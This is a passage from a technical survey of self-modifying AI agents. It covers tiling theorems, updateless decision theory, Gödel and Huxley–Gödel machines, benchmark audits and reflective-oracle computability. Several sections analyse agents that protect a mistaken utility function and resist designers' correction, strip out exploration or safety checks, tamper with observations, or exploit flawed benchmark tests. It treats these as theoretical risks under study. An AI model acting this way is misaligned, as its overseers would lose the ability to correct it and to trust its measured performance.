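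A realistic agent may still rewrite itself. It could install a faster program that makes the same moves, or one that makes different but equally good moves. The theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. In 2012, Bill Hibbard had proved only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is also true of ignorant agents. For the ignorant chess player, leaving itself alone and typing the command are both optimal.

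The theorem does not cover histories that never arise. A chess agent that never opens with a certain move may install a successor that would play absurdly after that move. This does no harm as long as the agent's foresight is perfect. But if radiation flipped a bit and the successor made the move anyway, its bad replies would matter.

The same reasoning makes a realistic agent protect a utility function that its designers got wrong, and resist their attempts to correct it. If the designers meant the utility function to change as the agent learned about their values, the agent would prefer to rewrite itself so that it stopped learning. It might also remove a rule that makes it explore at random, since exploring usually lowers its expected utility. The agent could still tamper with the chess program so that the program reports wins, because this changes the agent's observations without changing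 its utility function.

### Updateless decision theory

Abram Demski thinks perfect foresight makes it too easy for an agent to trust its successor. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he says reflective oracles permit a kind of "prophecy", in which a computation can look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. A tiling theorem that relies on such foresight would not explain how an agent can trust a successor whose actions it cannot foresee in detail. Demski has also lost interest in approaches based on Löb's theorem, because he expects results about probabilities to be strong enough and to need solutions that look less suspicious.

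Demski and colleagues therefore looked for a theorem about an agent that knows how its later self decides but not what it will decide. Their agent uses *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. After an observation *o*, the first version of the theory, UDT 1.0, chooses

> π*(*o*) = argmaxₐ E[*u* | π*(*o*) = *a*]

where π* is the agent's own policy and *u* is its utility. The expected value comes from the agent's *prior*, the probabilities it had before it observed anything. In effect, the agent asks which response to *o* it would have wanted to commit to in advance. It therefore pays the $10 in counterfactual mugging, even after the coin lands heads.

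An updateless agent can still use evidence, behaving as if it had updated when that is the better policy. Demski and colleagues consider a version of the puzzle in which the agent first watches some practice flips of a biased coin. Suppose Omega decides whether to pay the $100 based only on what the agent would have done after seeing those same flips. The agent should then estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11, since 100 × 1/11 = 10 × 10/11. But if Omega averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should always pay, as it would with a fair coin.

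This makes the agent depend heavily on its prior. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an entry Demski edited in 2026, notes that UDT works well in clearly defined problems with high prior probability, but in some senses does not learn.

### The button game

Dai noticed in 2010 that UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself because it chooses its response to each observation separately. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an experimenter asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

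If the agent thinks it will probably press red on the other occasion, it does better to press red now. The same reasoning applies to both presses, so it can end up with $5. If the experimenter did not say which press it was, the agent could not tell the two situations apart, so it would choose a single response for both and press green.

Dai's revised version, UDT 1.1, compares whole policies and so picks green both times. The tiling theorem described earlier follows almost immediately for UDT 1.1, but this version leaves the later agent no new thinking to do, so Demski and colleagues returned to UDT 1.0.

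### A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0

Suppose that when the agent makes its first press, it can also rewire itself so that it will press green the second time. It can pretend to do this as well. The theorem has five premises, which in the button game amount to the following:

- *Limited self-modification*: a self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
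- *Fine-grained fairness*: rewiring itself to press green second is worth exactly as much as pretending to, given that the agent will press green second anyway.
- *Faith in joint argmax*: call the most valuable combination of a first and a second press the best pair, leaving out first presses that involve rewiring. With a suitable first press, the agent values "my second press is whichever one belongs to the best pair" at least as highly as the best pair itself.
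- *Action coordination*: the agent is certain that the second press that looks best on its own is the one that belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of decision procedure*: the agent is certain that it will make whichever second press looks best on its own.

The agent also needs a coherent prior, one that obeys the laws of probability, and this prior must cover the agent's own expected values. Logical omniscience is not assumed, but faith in joint argmax comes close to requiring it. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be.

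Let *m* be any self-modifying first action, and let *b* be the second action that it forces. The proof that the agent does not strictly prefer *m* is a chain of comparisons:

1. By fine-grained fairness, *m* is worth as much as pretending to do *m*, given that the second action is *b*.
2. Pretending to do *m* and then doing *b* is one of the possible pairs, so it is worth at most as much as the best pair.
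3. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth at most as much as some ordinary first action together with "my second action is whichever one belongs to the best pair".
4. By action coordination, the agent can replace this description with "my second action is whichever one looks best on its own".
5. The agent is already certain that this will be true, by knowledge of its decision procedure, so supposing it changes nothing. What remains is the value of an ordinary first action.

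So *m* is worth no more than the best action without self-modification. The agent never needs to know which second action it will take.

### When the options tie

The theorem allows the agent to be indifferent. If it is certain that it will press green the second time, then pressing green now is worth $10 whether or not it also rewires itself. Either choice counts as trust under Demski and colleagues' definition.

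Indifference alone does not make an agent safe. The ignorant chess player also had no strict preference for typing the command, yet typing it would have ruined its play. UDT 1.0 is safer because, if *m* ties with the best ordinary action, every comparison in the proof must be an equality, so *m* forces an action that belongs to one of the best pairs.

But "best" here means best according to the prior. Suppose a robot is certain that its smoke alarm will never ring. Every response to the alarm then has the same expected utility, so the robot may rewire itself to ignore the alarm. Hibbard assumed that an agent changes itself only if the change is strictly better, which would prevent this, but the theorem of Demski and colleagues doesn't include that rule.

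### Testing the coordination premise

In the button game, let *q* be the prior probability that the second press is green, regardless of the first press. Pressing green first is worth 10*q* dollars, and pressing red first is worth 5(1 − *q*) dollars. Pressing green and rewiring is worth $10 for any *q*.

| *q* | Green first | Red first | Green first, with rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $2 | $4 | $10 |
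| 0.9 | $9 | $0.50 | $10 |
| 1 | $10 | $0 | $10 |

When *q* is 0.2, the agent strictly prefers to rewire itself. This does not contradict the theorem, because action coordination fails. Green belongs to the best pair, but the agent thinks red will probably look better on its own. Rewiring is also the right choice, since it gets the agent the $10 that UDT 1.1 would have earned.

Better foresight would not solve the problem. An agent that correctly foresees that the second press will be red should press red on the first press too. If it reasons the same way about the second press, it will press red again, as it foresaw.

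When *q* is 0.9, the agent would press green without any rewiring, and we suppose it would do so the second time too. It would still prefer to rewire itself, and would pay up to $1 to do so, even though the rewiring would change nothing. The premise requires certainty, because a 10% doubt about its own later choice is enough to make the agent rewire itself.

An earlier theorem in the same paper assumes more directly that there are no coordination problems. It requires that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good when judged separately. Demski and colleagues call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption", because the agent then trusts itself only by assuming that its decisions are good. A variant in their appendix requires that learning one of the agent's choices never changes which other choice is best. The button game violates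 this even when the agent is sure it will press green, because if it learned that one press was red, it should make the other red too. The main theorem does not have this requirement.

### Attempts to weaken the premises

If the agent has not worked out which press belongs to the best pair, it may value the description "whichever one belongs to the best pair" at $8 and the pair itself at $10. It could then prefer rewiring, which specifies the green button, to leaving the choice to its later self. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a note on the personal website of a mathematics PhD student who gives only the name Ed, observes that if the description can be worth up to ε less than the best pair, the agent prefers a self-modification by at most ε. This bound is easy to check because the proof uses faith in joint argmax only once.

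Ed also claims that the gap shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns. The argument for this is much longer and needs further conditions. In one version, what the agent does after one observation must give no evidence about what it does after another. A second version requires the agent to keep trying every combination of actions forever, though less and less often, and so has the usual problem that some actions are fatal. These claims are less secure than the simple bound, which readers can verify.

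Demski and colleagues think that limited self-modification could be weakened a good deal, though not entirely. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences. In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), Demski reports a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, which no longer treats self-modifying actions as a separate class with certain effects. Instead, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. He considers this an incremental improvement. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at the research training programme MATS, he has since made perfecting decision theory a lower priority, and studies when one reasoner with limited computing power should trust another.

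### Agents that choose almost optimally

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens to realistic agents that are not perfectly rational. They kept the model of Everitt and colleagues but allowed the agent to be an *ε-optimizer*, whose expected total utility is within ε of the best possible. They proved that if such an agent can rewrite itself, its expected loss from step *t* onwards can be as large as

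> the smaller of ε / γ^(*t* − 1) and 1 / (1 − γ)

This loss is measured from step *t*, without discounting for the steps that have already passed. The first quantity grows exponentially because the agent's error is small only when judged from the start, where a loss of δ at step *t* counts for only γ^(*t* − 1) × δ. The second quantity is the highest total that any agent could achieve.

Suppose the chess player has ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, and someone offers it a rewrite that would make it play well for 66 days and carelessly ever after. From day 67, the player would lose 0.7 a day, which adds up to 7 when discounted to day 67. Discounted to the first day, the loss is 0.9⁶⁶ × 7, or about 0.007. That is less than ε, so an ε-optimizer may accept the rewrite.

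The guarantee disappears faster with heavier discounting. If ε is a thousandth of the highest possible total, the whole total can be at risk after 10 steps when γ is 0.5, after 66 steps when γ is 0.9, and after 688 steps when γ is 0.99.

These figures are averages over possible histories, and a particular history can go wrong much sooner. To adapt an example from Tětek and colleagues, suppose a signal has a 0.001 chance of appearing on the first day. With γ = 0.9, the agent may accept a successor that gets nothing from the second day onwards if the signal appears. It would then lose 9 out of a possible 10, but the expected loss is only 0.009.

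Tětek and colleagues contrast this with an agent that cannot rewrite itself and stays within ε of the best plan at every step. The contrast depends on the fixed agent continuing to choose well, since a fixed program that was nearly optimal only as judged on the first day could decline in the same way, by playing poorly from day 67. Self-modification matters because it lets the agent replace a procedure that would have kept its errors small with one that would not.

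They also studied agents that choose perfectly but rely on incorrect information. The table gives upper limits on the loss for γ = 0.9, except in the last row, where the agent uses γ = 0.9 but the correct value is 0.99.

| What is wrong with the agent | Size of the error | Upper limit on the loss, as a share of the highest possible total | Does the limit grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chooses imperfectly | 0.01 in total at the start | 0.1% at first, 100% after 66 steps | yes |
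| Its utility function is inaccurate | up to 0.01 per step | 2% | no |
| Its forecasts of percepts are inaccurate | up to 0.01 in probability | 16.5% | no |
| It discounts the future too heavily | 0.9 instead of 0.99 | about 87% | no |

The last three limits stay constant because the agent still chooses perfectly by its own standards, and so installs only successors that choose perfectly by those standards too, as in the theorem of Everitt and colleagues. These limits can still be very large. For example, an overly impatient agent may take a reward of 1 a day for a week and then nothing, instead of waiting a week for a reward that lasts forever.

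An agent that makes each choice by asking a reflective oracle one exact question avoids the first kind of error, although it can still have mistaken beliefs. An agent that plans only a limited number of steps ahead can still make that error. With γ = 0.9, ignoring everything after the first 50 steps can reduce the value it obtains by up to 0.9⁵⁰ × 10, or about 0.05.

The declines that Tětek and colleagues describe are worst cases. They assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody steps in to correct it. If the designers care only about the discounted total, the loss is at most ε. It becomes serious if they chose the discount factor for convenience, perhaps because planning for the distant future takes too much computation, but still want the agent to perform well years later. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew its choices were imperfect would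 be more reluctant to rewrite itself. This knowledge might not help in their model, because the agent's reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors.

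## An oracle for the long-run value of a successor's descendants

Everitt and colleagues assume that a realistic agent knows how every successor would behave. A *Gödel machine* instead must prove that a successor is worth installing. Schmidhuber designed it in *Gödel Machines* (2003) as a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its proof search.

### Rewriting only after a proof

The machine starts with two parts. One part acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, the environment and the utility function. Utility is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life, and it accounts for the time spent searching for proofs.

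The searcher looks for a rewriting program together with a proof of this *target theorem*:

> Running the rewriting program at time *t* gives a higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is and continuing to search.

If it finds one and there is still time to make the switch by *t*, the machine runs the rewriting program.

Suppose one rewrite is worth 60, but by searching longer the machine would find another worth 65, after subtracting the value lost to the extra search. The target theorem is then false for the first rewrite, so a machine with sound axioms cannot prove it and keeps searching. Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* is the general result that any rewrite the machine makes is better than waiting for an alternative. He assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but the result requires them to be sound.

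The machine does not have to calculate either utility if it can prove which is higher. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling a routine's speed is worth the moment it takes to install the new version. But the machine must ignore any change that it cannot prove is an improvement. Because of the Löbian obstacle, this rules out many successors that rely on the same theory as the machine.

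Even when a proof exists, finding it may take too long. The searcher tries every proof-generating program and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. If the right program is 40 bits long and needs one second, the search takes roughly 2⁴⁰ seconds, or about 35,000 years. Schmidhuber calls this search optimal in order because the factor of 2⁴⁰ doesn't depend on how hard the theorem is. The machine can also replace the searcher with a faster one once it proves that the replacement is worthwhile.

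### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The *Huxley–Gödel Machine* (HGM) of Wang and colleagues replaces the proof with a number. It works with coding agents, programs that direct a language model to read, edit and test code. An agent modifies itself by editing its own program, leaving the language model unchanged. Repeated modifications produce a family tree of agents. An agent and all its descendants form a *clade*, a term the paper takes from the biologist Julian Huxley.

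The number is the agent's *clade-metaproductivity* (CMP):

> CMP(T, *a*) = E[U(the top-ranked agent in *a*'s clade when the search ends)]

Here T is the current tree, *a* is the agent to modify next, and U is an agent's true success rate on the test tasks. The expected value averages over all the ways the search might continue after modifying *a*. The search policy determines how the search continues and how it ranks the agents at the end, so an agent's CMP can change if the policy or the remaining budget changes.

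Suppose an initial agent has two children, A and B, and that each later agent has a single child:

- A scores 55%, and its descendants score 56%, 54% and 57%.
- B scores 45%, and its descendants score 50%, 62% and 70%.

If the search spends its remaining budget on one line and ranks agents by their true scores, the two values of CMP are:

| Modifications left | CMP of A | CMP of B | Better agent to modify |
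|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 50% | A |
| 2 | 56% | 62% | B |
| 3 | 57% | 70% | B |

A search that always modifies the agent with the highest score would use all three modifications on A's line and end with an agent that scores 57% at best. A search with a CMP oracle would choose B and reach 70%.

### What the theorem guarantees

Wang and colleagues prove that access to a CMP oracle is enough to implement a Gödel machine in a simplified setting. They assume that:

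- only the final agent's utility matters, and nothing earns a reward before the end;
- tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it takes the test or on what happened before;
- the axioms are complete and include full knowledge of the utility function;
- searching for proofs costs nothing;
- the budget is finite and known, and each self-modification costs exactly one unit.

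In this setting, the machine holds a parent and its child. It can accept the child, which becomes the parent, or reject it and keep the current parent. The parent then produces a new child, and the budget falls by one. When the budget runs out, the machine returns either the current parent or the current child.

1. Suppose the machine chooses agent *a* as the next parent. From then on, it can return only *a* or an agent that descends from *a*.
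2. The expected utility of the agent it finally returns is therefore the CMP of *a*.
3. A Gödel machine accepts the child if it can prove that this expected utility is higher for the child than for the parent. With complete axioms and free proofs, it can prove this whenever it is true.
4. The oracle supplies both numbers, so a program that compares them makes the same choice. If they are equal, it keeps the parent, as the Gödel machine does.

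The oracle's answers are well defined because the budget is finite, even though the CMP of *a* depends on later choices that rely on the same oracle. With no budget left, the machine returns the agent with the higher utility. This determines the correct answers with one unit left, which determine those with two, and so on. The oracle therefore doesn't need the random answers that a reflective oracle gives.

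The proof is short because the oracle supplies the quantity that the machine needs to compare. The assumptions also remove much of what makes the original problem hard. Because the axioms are complete, every useful rewrite has a proof, so the Löbian obstacle cannot arise. The original machine has only one life, so it cannot repeat a trial and every reward counts. In the simplified setting, harm that an intermediate agent causes matters only if it affects the final score.

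The theorem also does not cover estimates of CMP. If each estimate could be wrong by one percentage point, a single choice could reduce expected utility by up to two points, and ten choices could reduce it by up to 20.

### Estimating CMP from existing agents

HGM estimates an agent's CMP by pooling all the test results in its clade:

> estimated CMP = tests passed in the clade / tests taken in the clade

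HGM's estimate is an average over the clade's tests, whereas the true CMP depends on the best agent that the clade will produce. Suppose that A and its first child have passed 67 of 120 tests, or 55.8%, while B, its child and its grandchild have pass rates of 45%, 50% and 62%. If B and its two descendants have taken 100 tests each, they have passed 45 + 50 + 62 = 157 of 300, or 52.3%, and A looks better. If B and its child have taken only 20 tests each and the grandchild has taken 100, the total is 9 + 10 + 62 = 81 of 140, or 57.9%, and B looks better. HGM therefore tests promising agents more often, which brings the average closer to the clade's best score.

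An agent without descendants has only its own results, so at first HGM also rates A above B. It can discover B's potential only by modifying B despite the lower score. To allow for this, it uses Thompson sampling, this time drawing a plausible success rate for each agent. The search repeats these steps:

1. If the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, HGM creates a new agent. Otherwise, it runs a test. This rule allows about 55 agents after 800 tests.
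2. To create an agent, it draws a success rate for each existing agent based on the results of that agent's whole clade, and modifies the agent with the highest draw.
3. To run a test, it draws a success rate for each agent based on that agent's own results, and gives the agent with the highest draw a single task.

The draws vary less as the budget runs out, so the search increasingly favours the agents that look best. At the end, HGM scores each agent cautiously, by a low percentile of its plausible success rates, and returns the agent with the highest score. For an agent that has passed 9 of 10 tests, the first percentile is about 53%. For one that has passed 60 of 80, it is above 60%, so HGM would return the second agent despite its lower pass rate.

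HGM runs many tests at once, which introduces a bias. Agents usually finish easy tasks sooner, so an agent with few results looks better than it is. Wang and colleagues report that many agents passed their first ten completed tasks and then did much worse, but that the bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests.

### Comparison with other self-improving agents

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) had already replaced proofs with tests. Its system (DGM) keeps an archive of agents and admits a new one only if it compiles and can still edit code. DGM chooses parents at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores and how many children they already have. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) always modifies the agent with the best score so far. Both systems test each new agent immediately on a series of tasks, whereas HGM can abandon an unpromising agent after a few failures.

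Wang and colleagues tested whether scores predict good descendants by correlating each agent's estimated CMP with the best score among its descendants. They used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing problems in real open-source software, and Polyglot, a set of programming problems in several languages. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none. With each estimate weighted by the number of tests behind it, the correlations on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot were 0.78 and 0.63 for HGM, 0.29 and 0.38 for DGM, and 0.44 and 0.27 for SICA.

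The paper removed the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant from HGM's estimates, so that the estimates did not include the score they were meant to predict. HGM still had an advantage, because it could use results from other descendants while the other two systems used only the agent's own score. The correlations also come from the different trees that the three systems grew. The correlations show that results from some branches of a family help predict the best result in another, but not that HGM can identify a promising agent before it has descendants.

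Each system then had a budget of 800 tests, starting from the same initial agent:

| System | SWE-bench subset (initially 40%) | CPU-hours | Polyglot (initially 20.3%) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |

SICA ran into repeated errors on the SWE-bench subset after 360 tests. The large saving in computing time comes partly from running modifications and tests in parallel. The difference in scores is much less certain, because 56.7% and 53.3% of 60 tasks are 34 and 32 successes, and a gap of two tasks could easily be due to chance.

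A longer run used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and a budget of 8,000 tests. The initial agent scored 53.2% with the language model GPT-5 mini, and the best agent that HGM found scored 61.4%. To check whether the improvement carried over to other tasks, Wang and colleagues tested this best agent on SWE-bench Lite and compared it with SWE-agent, a leading human-designed system. Of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, 93 also appear in SWE-bench Verified, leaving 207 that HGM had not used.

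| Agent | Language model | 207 unused tasks | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | GPT-5 mini | 34.8% | 44.0% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-5 mini | 39.6% | 47.6% |
| HGM's agent | GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 49.0% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.3% | 56.7% |
| HGM's agent | GPT-5 | 48.8% | 57.3% |

HGM's agent solved 11 more of the unused tasks than its ancestor did with the same model, so at least some of the improvement seems to carry over. It beat SWE-agent by one task with GPT-5 mini (83 to 82) and by one task with the stronger models (101 to 100), though the two systems used different models in the second comparison. These results support the claim that HGM's agent matches the best human designs on this benchmark, but not that it surpasses them.

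*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps HGM's method for choosing which agent to modify but changes how the agent is modified. In HGM, an agent edits its code after examining one failed attempt at one task. In the new system, an agent can also compare its attempts at several tasks, or its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another line. Liu and colleagues report consistent gains over methods that examine one attempt at a time. An agent's descendants, and therefore its CMP, depend on how it is asked to modify itself as well as on its code.

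### Flaws in the benchmark

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the main benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and at least 16% of the benchmark. Some tests rejected correct code because it did not use a function name that the task description never mentioned.

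OpenAI also found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce the original solution or details of the problem text for some tasks, so they had seen those tasks in training. It did not test GPT-5 mini, but the tasks come from public code that many developers use to train models.

Faulty tests lower an agent's score and memorised solutions raise it, so 61.4% is not a reliable measure of the share of such problems the agent could solve in new software. Comparisons between agents with the same model are safer, because the agents face the same tests and can draw on the same memorised material. But a modification might still raise the score by helping the model recall old solutions or guess the output a faulty test requires. Testing on SWE-bench Lite does little to rule this out, since its tasks come from the same original benchmark. HGM's agent scored 27.0% on part of SWE-bench-Live,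 a newer benchmark, against a previous best of 24.7%, though with a newer model.

A perfect CMP oracle would not solve this problem. If U is the success rate on a flawed benchmark, the oracle identifies the agents whose descendants will score highest on that benchmark, even if those descendants do so by exploiting its flaws.

### When a self-modifying agent can still learn

Improving an agent's scores on existing tasks can also weaken its ability to learn. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) asked when an agent that rewrites its own learning system keeps its guarantee of learning from examples. The guarantee is *distribution-free*, meaning that some fixed number of examples, whatever their source, is enough for the agent to find, with high probability, a rule almost as accurate as the best in the family it considers.

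The number of examples needed depends on the family's *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases for which some rule in the family matches each possible combination of yes and no answers. For example, the family of alarms that stay silent below some temperature and sound above it has a VC dimension of 1, because an alarm can be set to give either answer at one temperature, but none can sound at 20 degrees and stay silent at 30. If the alarms still start silent but may switch between silence and sound up to *n* times as the temperature rises, the VC dimension is *n*.

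The agent in the paper accepts a modification exactly when it can prove that the change immediately increases its utility. A family of rules is *reachable* if the agent could arrive at it through a series of such modifications. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that the guarantee survives if and only if

> there is a finite number K such that every reachable family has a VC dimension of at most K.

If such a K exists, the number of examples needed for K is enough for every reachable family. If not, the agent can reach families with arbitrarily large VC dimensions. The number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the VC dimension, so no fixed number is enough for all of them, even though each family's VC dimension is finite. For example, an alarm that can always add one more switch point violates the condition, although it never has infinitely many.

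The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and come from a single unchanging source, and that the agent chooses the rule with the fewest errors on them. It concerns guarantees that hold for every possible source, so an agent that violates the condition may still learn well from the data it encounters. The condition also assumes that the agent keeps enough memory to apply its learning method. An agent that moves to a machine with fixed memory can lose the guarantee even for the simple alarm, if the threshold can be any whole number.

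To preserve the guarantee, Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose accepting a modification only if it passes two checks. The new family's VC dimension must stay within a limit fixed in advance, and the new rule must make clearly fewer errors on separate validation data. For example, if measured error rates may be off by up to 0.03, and each modification should reduce the true error rate by at least 0.02, the measured rate must fall by at least 2 × 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.08. An agent that starts with an error rate of 0.30 and can at best reach 0.10 will then, with high probability, accept at most ten modifications.

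HGM has no such limit on the complexity of its agents. Setting one would be hard, because a coding agent can change its tools, instructions and way of learning all at once. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest simple substitutes for VC dimension, such as the number of functions in an agent's tool library, but they leave open how to calculate a useful limit when several parts change together.

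## What remains when the oracle is replaced by a computation

The Huxley–Gödel Machine runs on ordinary computers because it replaces its oracle with an estimate from test results. A program can also replace a reflective oracle by producing better and better guesses at the oracle's answers, but it cannot show how good the current guess is.

### Guesses that converge without warning

A number is *limit-computable* if a program can list guesses that converge to it. Kusum adds that this requires "no computable rate of convergence", so the program need not indicate how close its guesses are. Wyeth and colleagues contrast such numbers with *estimable* ones, which a program can compute to any accuracy chosen in advance, such as one part in a thousand.

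The halting problem shows the difference between reaching the right answer and knowing that it is final. Let the correct answer be 1 if some program halts and 0 if it runs forever. We guess 0, run the program one step at a time, and change the guess to 1 if the program halts. The guess changes at most once and always ends up right. But a guess that is still 0 after a billion steps may be final or may change at the next step.

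Many reflective oracles are not even limit-computable, because a reflective oracle may assign any *q* to a machine that never halts, including a number that no program can approximate. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues extended the result to machines with more than two outputs.

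### Searching for a consistent table of answers

The program numbers all possible questions, each of which consists of a machine, a history and a threshold. At stage *k* it considers only the first *k* questions, and only tables in which every probability of a yes is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. At stage 3, for example, each of the three questions has nine possible probabilities (0, ⅛, ¼ and so on up to 1), so there are 9³ = 729 tables.

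The search then works roughly as follows:

1. The program runs each machine in the first *k* questions for at most *k* steps, taking the oracle's answers from the table and allowing for rounding.
2. It rejects the table if the outputs so far contradict it. If a successor has already output 1 with probability 0.7, a table that gives any answer but a certain yes at the threshold ½ fails.
3. It links each surviving table to those at the next stage that give nearly the same answers to the old questions, moving none of them by more than 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹.
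4. It follows the first chain of linked tables, in some fixed order, that reaches the current stage. When all the continuations of a table fail, it backs up and tries another.

Rounding the answers of any reflective oracle gives a chain that never fails, so the search always has a chain it can follow. Each stage has finitely many tables, so the program abandons only finitely many before it settles on one. On the chain it finally follows, the changes after stage *k* add up to at most 2⁻ᵏ, so the answers converge. Wyeth and colleagues need a slightly different construction to make the answers fit a single *q* for each machine.

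The machine M does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. While *k* is too small for M to finish, the check allows the table to contain any answer to M's question, but once *k* is large enough, it allows only ½.

The search is far too slow to use in practice. At stage 10 there are already 1,025¹⁰ tables, or about 10³⁰. When several answers are consistent, the result also depends on which tables the search tries first. The obliging successor, for example, keeps its safety check only if the oracle predicts that it will, so an arbitrary search order can decide whether it keeps the check.

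### Why no error bound is possible

Suppose a successor calculates for a trillion steps and then removes its safety check, which counts as an output of 1. Before stage one trillion, nothing contradicts a table that gives this output a probability of 0, so the program may report 0 at every stage. An agent that saw the same answer for so long would have good reason to think the answer would not change. The agent could wait for the successor to finish, but by then it would have simulated the successor. If the successor might never halt, the agent would not know when to stop waiting.

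A better search would not remove the problem, because no reflective oracle has a computable error bound that covers every question. If a program could calculate a reflective oracle's answers to any requested accuracy, it could also calculate the forecasts of ξ, the predictor in reflective Solomonoff induction. But ξ learns to predict every sequence that a program produces, and no computable predictor can do this, since a program could run the predictor and always output the symbol with the lowest forecast probability.

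Wyeth and Hutter nevertheless regard limit-computability as a major advantage of reflective AIXI, because it gives the agent an *anytime algorithm*, which can be stopped at any time and still return its current best guess. No one has shown that AIXI has such an algorithm. It may require a limit of limits, where each guess is itself the limit of further guesses.

The theorems about such agents still assume that every decision can wait for the limit. For instance, Wyeth and colleagues prove that certain limit-computable players approach an equilibrium in any computable game. The theorem does not apply to a player that has to move after stage 10, using whatever table the search has reached by then.

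### Limiting the machines

Jessica Taylor suggested considering a finite set of randomised programs that always halt and ask the oracle only about one another. A program can then find the oracle's answers and confirm that it has found them. For each question, the successor's *q* is above the threshold, below it or equal to it, so *n* questions give 3ⁿ cases, or about 3.5 billion for twenty questions. Each case is a finite list of polynomial conditions, like the equation 1 − *r*² = ½ for the machine that asks its question twice. Tarski's method determines whether such a list has a solution.

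A cleverer method might skip most of these cases, but a method that is always fast would be surprising. Agents that choose their actions with a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium, so a fast way to compute these restricted oracles would also be a fast way to find equilibria. Nobody knows how to find equilibria quickly in general, even for two players.

The computation needed also grows faster than the abilities of the machines. Taylor made this point in a discussion of *World-models containing self-models*. An agent that runs every hypothesis of up to *l* bits for a time *t* needs a total time of about 2ˡ × *t*. With *l* = 20 and *t* = 1 second, this is about 12 days. A hypothesis that describes a world containing the agent would then have to predict a 12-day calculation in one second.

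A restricted oracle could supply the prediction, but no machine within the time limit could calculate the oracle's answers by such methods. Designers might calculate a table of answers beforehand and give it to both the agent and its successor. The table would cover only machines within the designers' chosen limits, and a successor that improved by using a longer program or more running time would soon exceed them.

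The original post in that discussion proposes doing without an oracle. It describes a system that plans by searching through possible sequences of actions, in a task where one action earns a fairly large reward but forces the system to do nothing for the rest of the episode. The search still assumes that the system can choose freely after taking that action. The post suggests learning a second model that predicts the next state of the world from the present state alone, and so includes the system's own behaviour. Taylor replied that this approach leaves the agent out instead of reasoning about it. If something in the source code will matter only in a situation that has not yet arisen, the system cannot find that out by reading the code and has to wait until the code runs.

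### Prices for mathematical sentences

*Logical induction*, which Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, was designed as a program rather than as an approximation to an oracle. It runs an imaginary market in mathematical sentences. Each day it sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence on a growing list. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true, so a price of $0.70 acts as a probability of 70%. Meanwhile, a separate process slowly proves theorems.

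The prices must meet the *logical induction criterion*, which requires that no *efficient trader* beats the market. An efficient trader is a program that chooses its trades for day *n* in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. It beats the market if its possible losses stay below a fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit, counting as possible any outcome consistent with the theorems proved so far.

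For example, suppose a market kept pricing sentences of the form "this program outputs an even number" at $0.50, although a quick test shows that nearly all of them are true. A trader could run the test and buy a share each day, and its gains would grow without limit. The market's prices must therefore come to reflect the pattern, even if proving any one of the sentences takes far longer.

To find prices that meet the criterion, the algorithm considers what a growing list of traders with limited budgets would buy and sell at every possible set of prices. Because each trader's orders must change smoothly as prices change, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that at some prices the traders as a group can gain nothing, whatever turns out to be true. The algorithm tries fractional prices until it finds some close enough to these, and it requires a closer approximation each day so that the traders'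 total gains stay finite.

The smoothness requirement prevents contradictions from self-reference, as random answers do for a reflective oracle. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence on day *n* is below $0.50". Any definite price seems to refute itself, just as any definite forecast of M does. As *n* grows, the prices of these sentences approach $0.50. Whether each sentence is true then depends on a price difference too small for a smooth trader to exploit reliably.

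### Deferring to later prices

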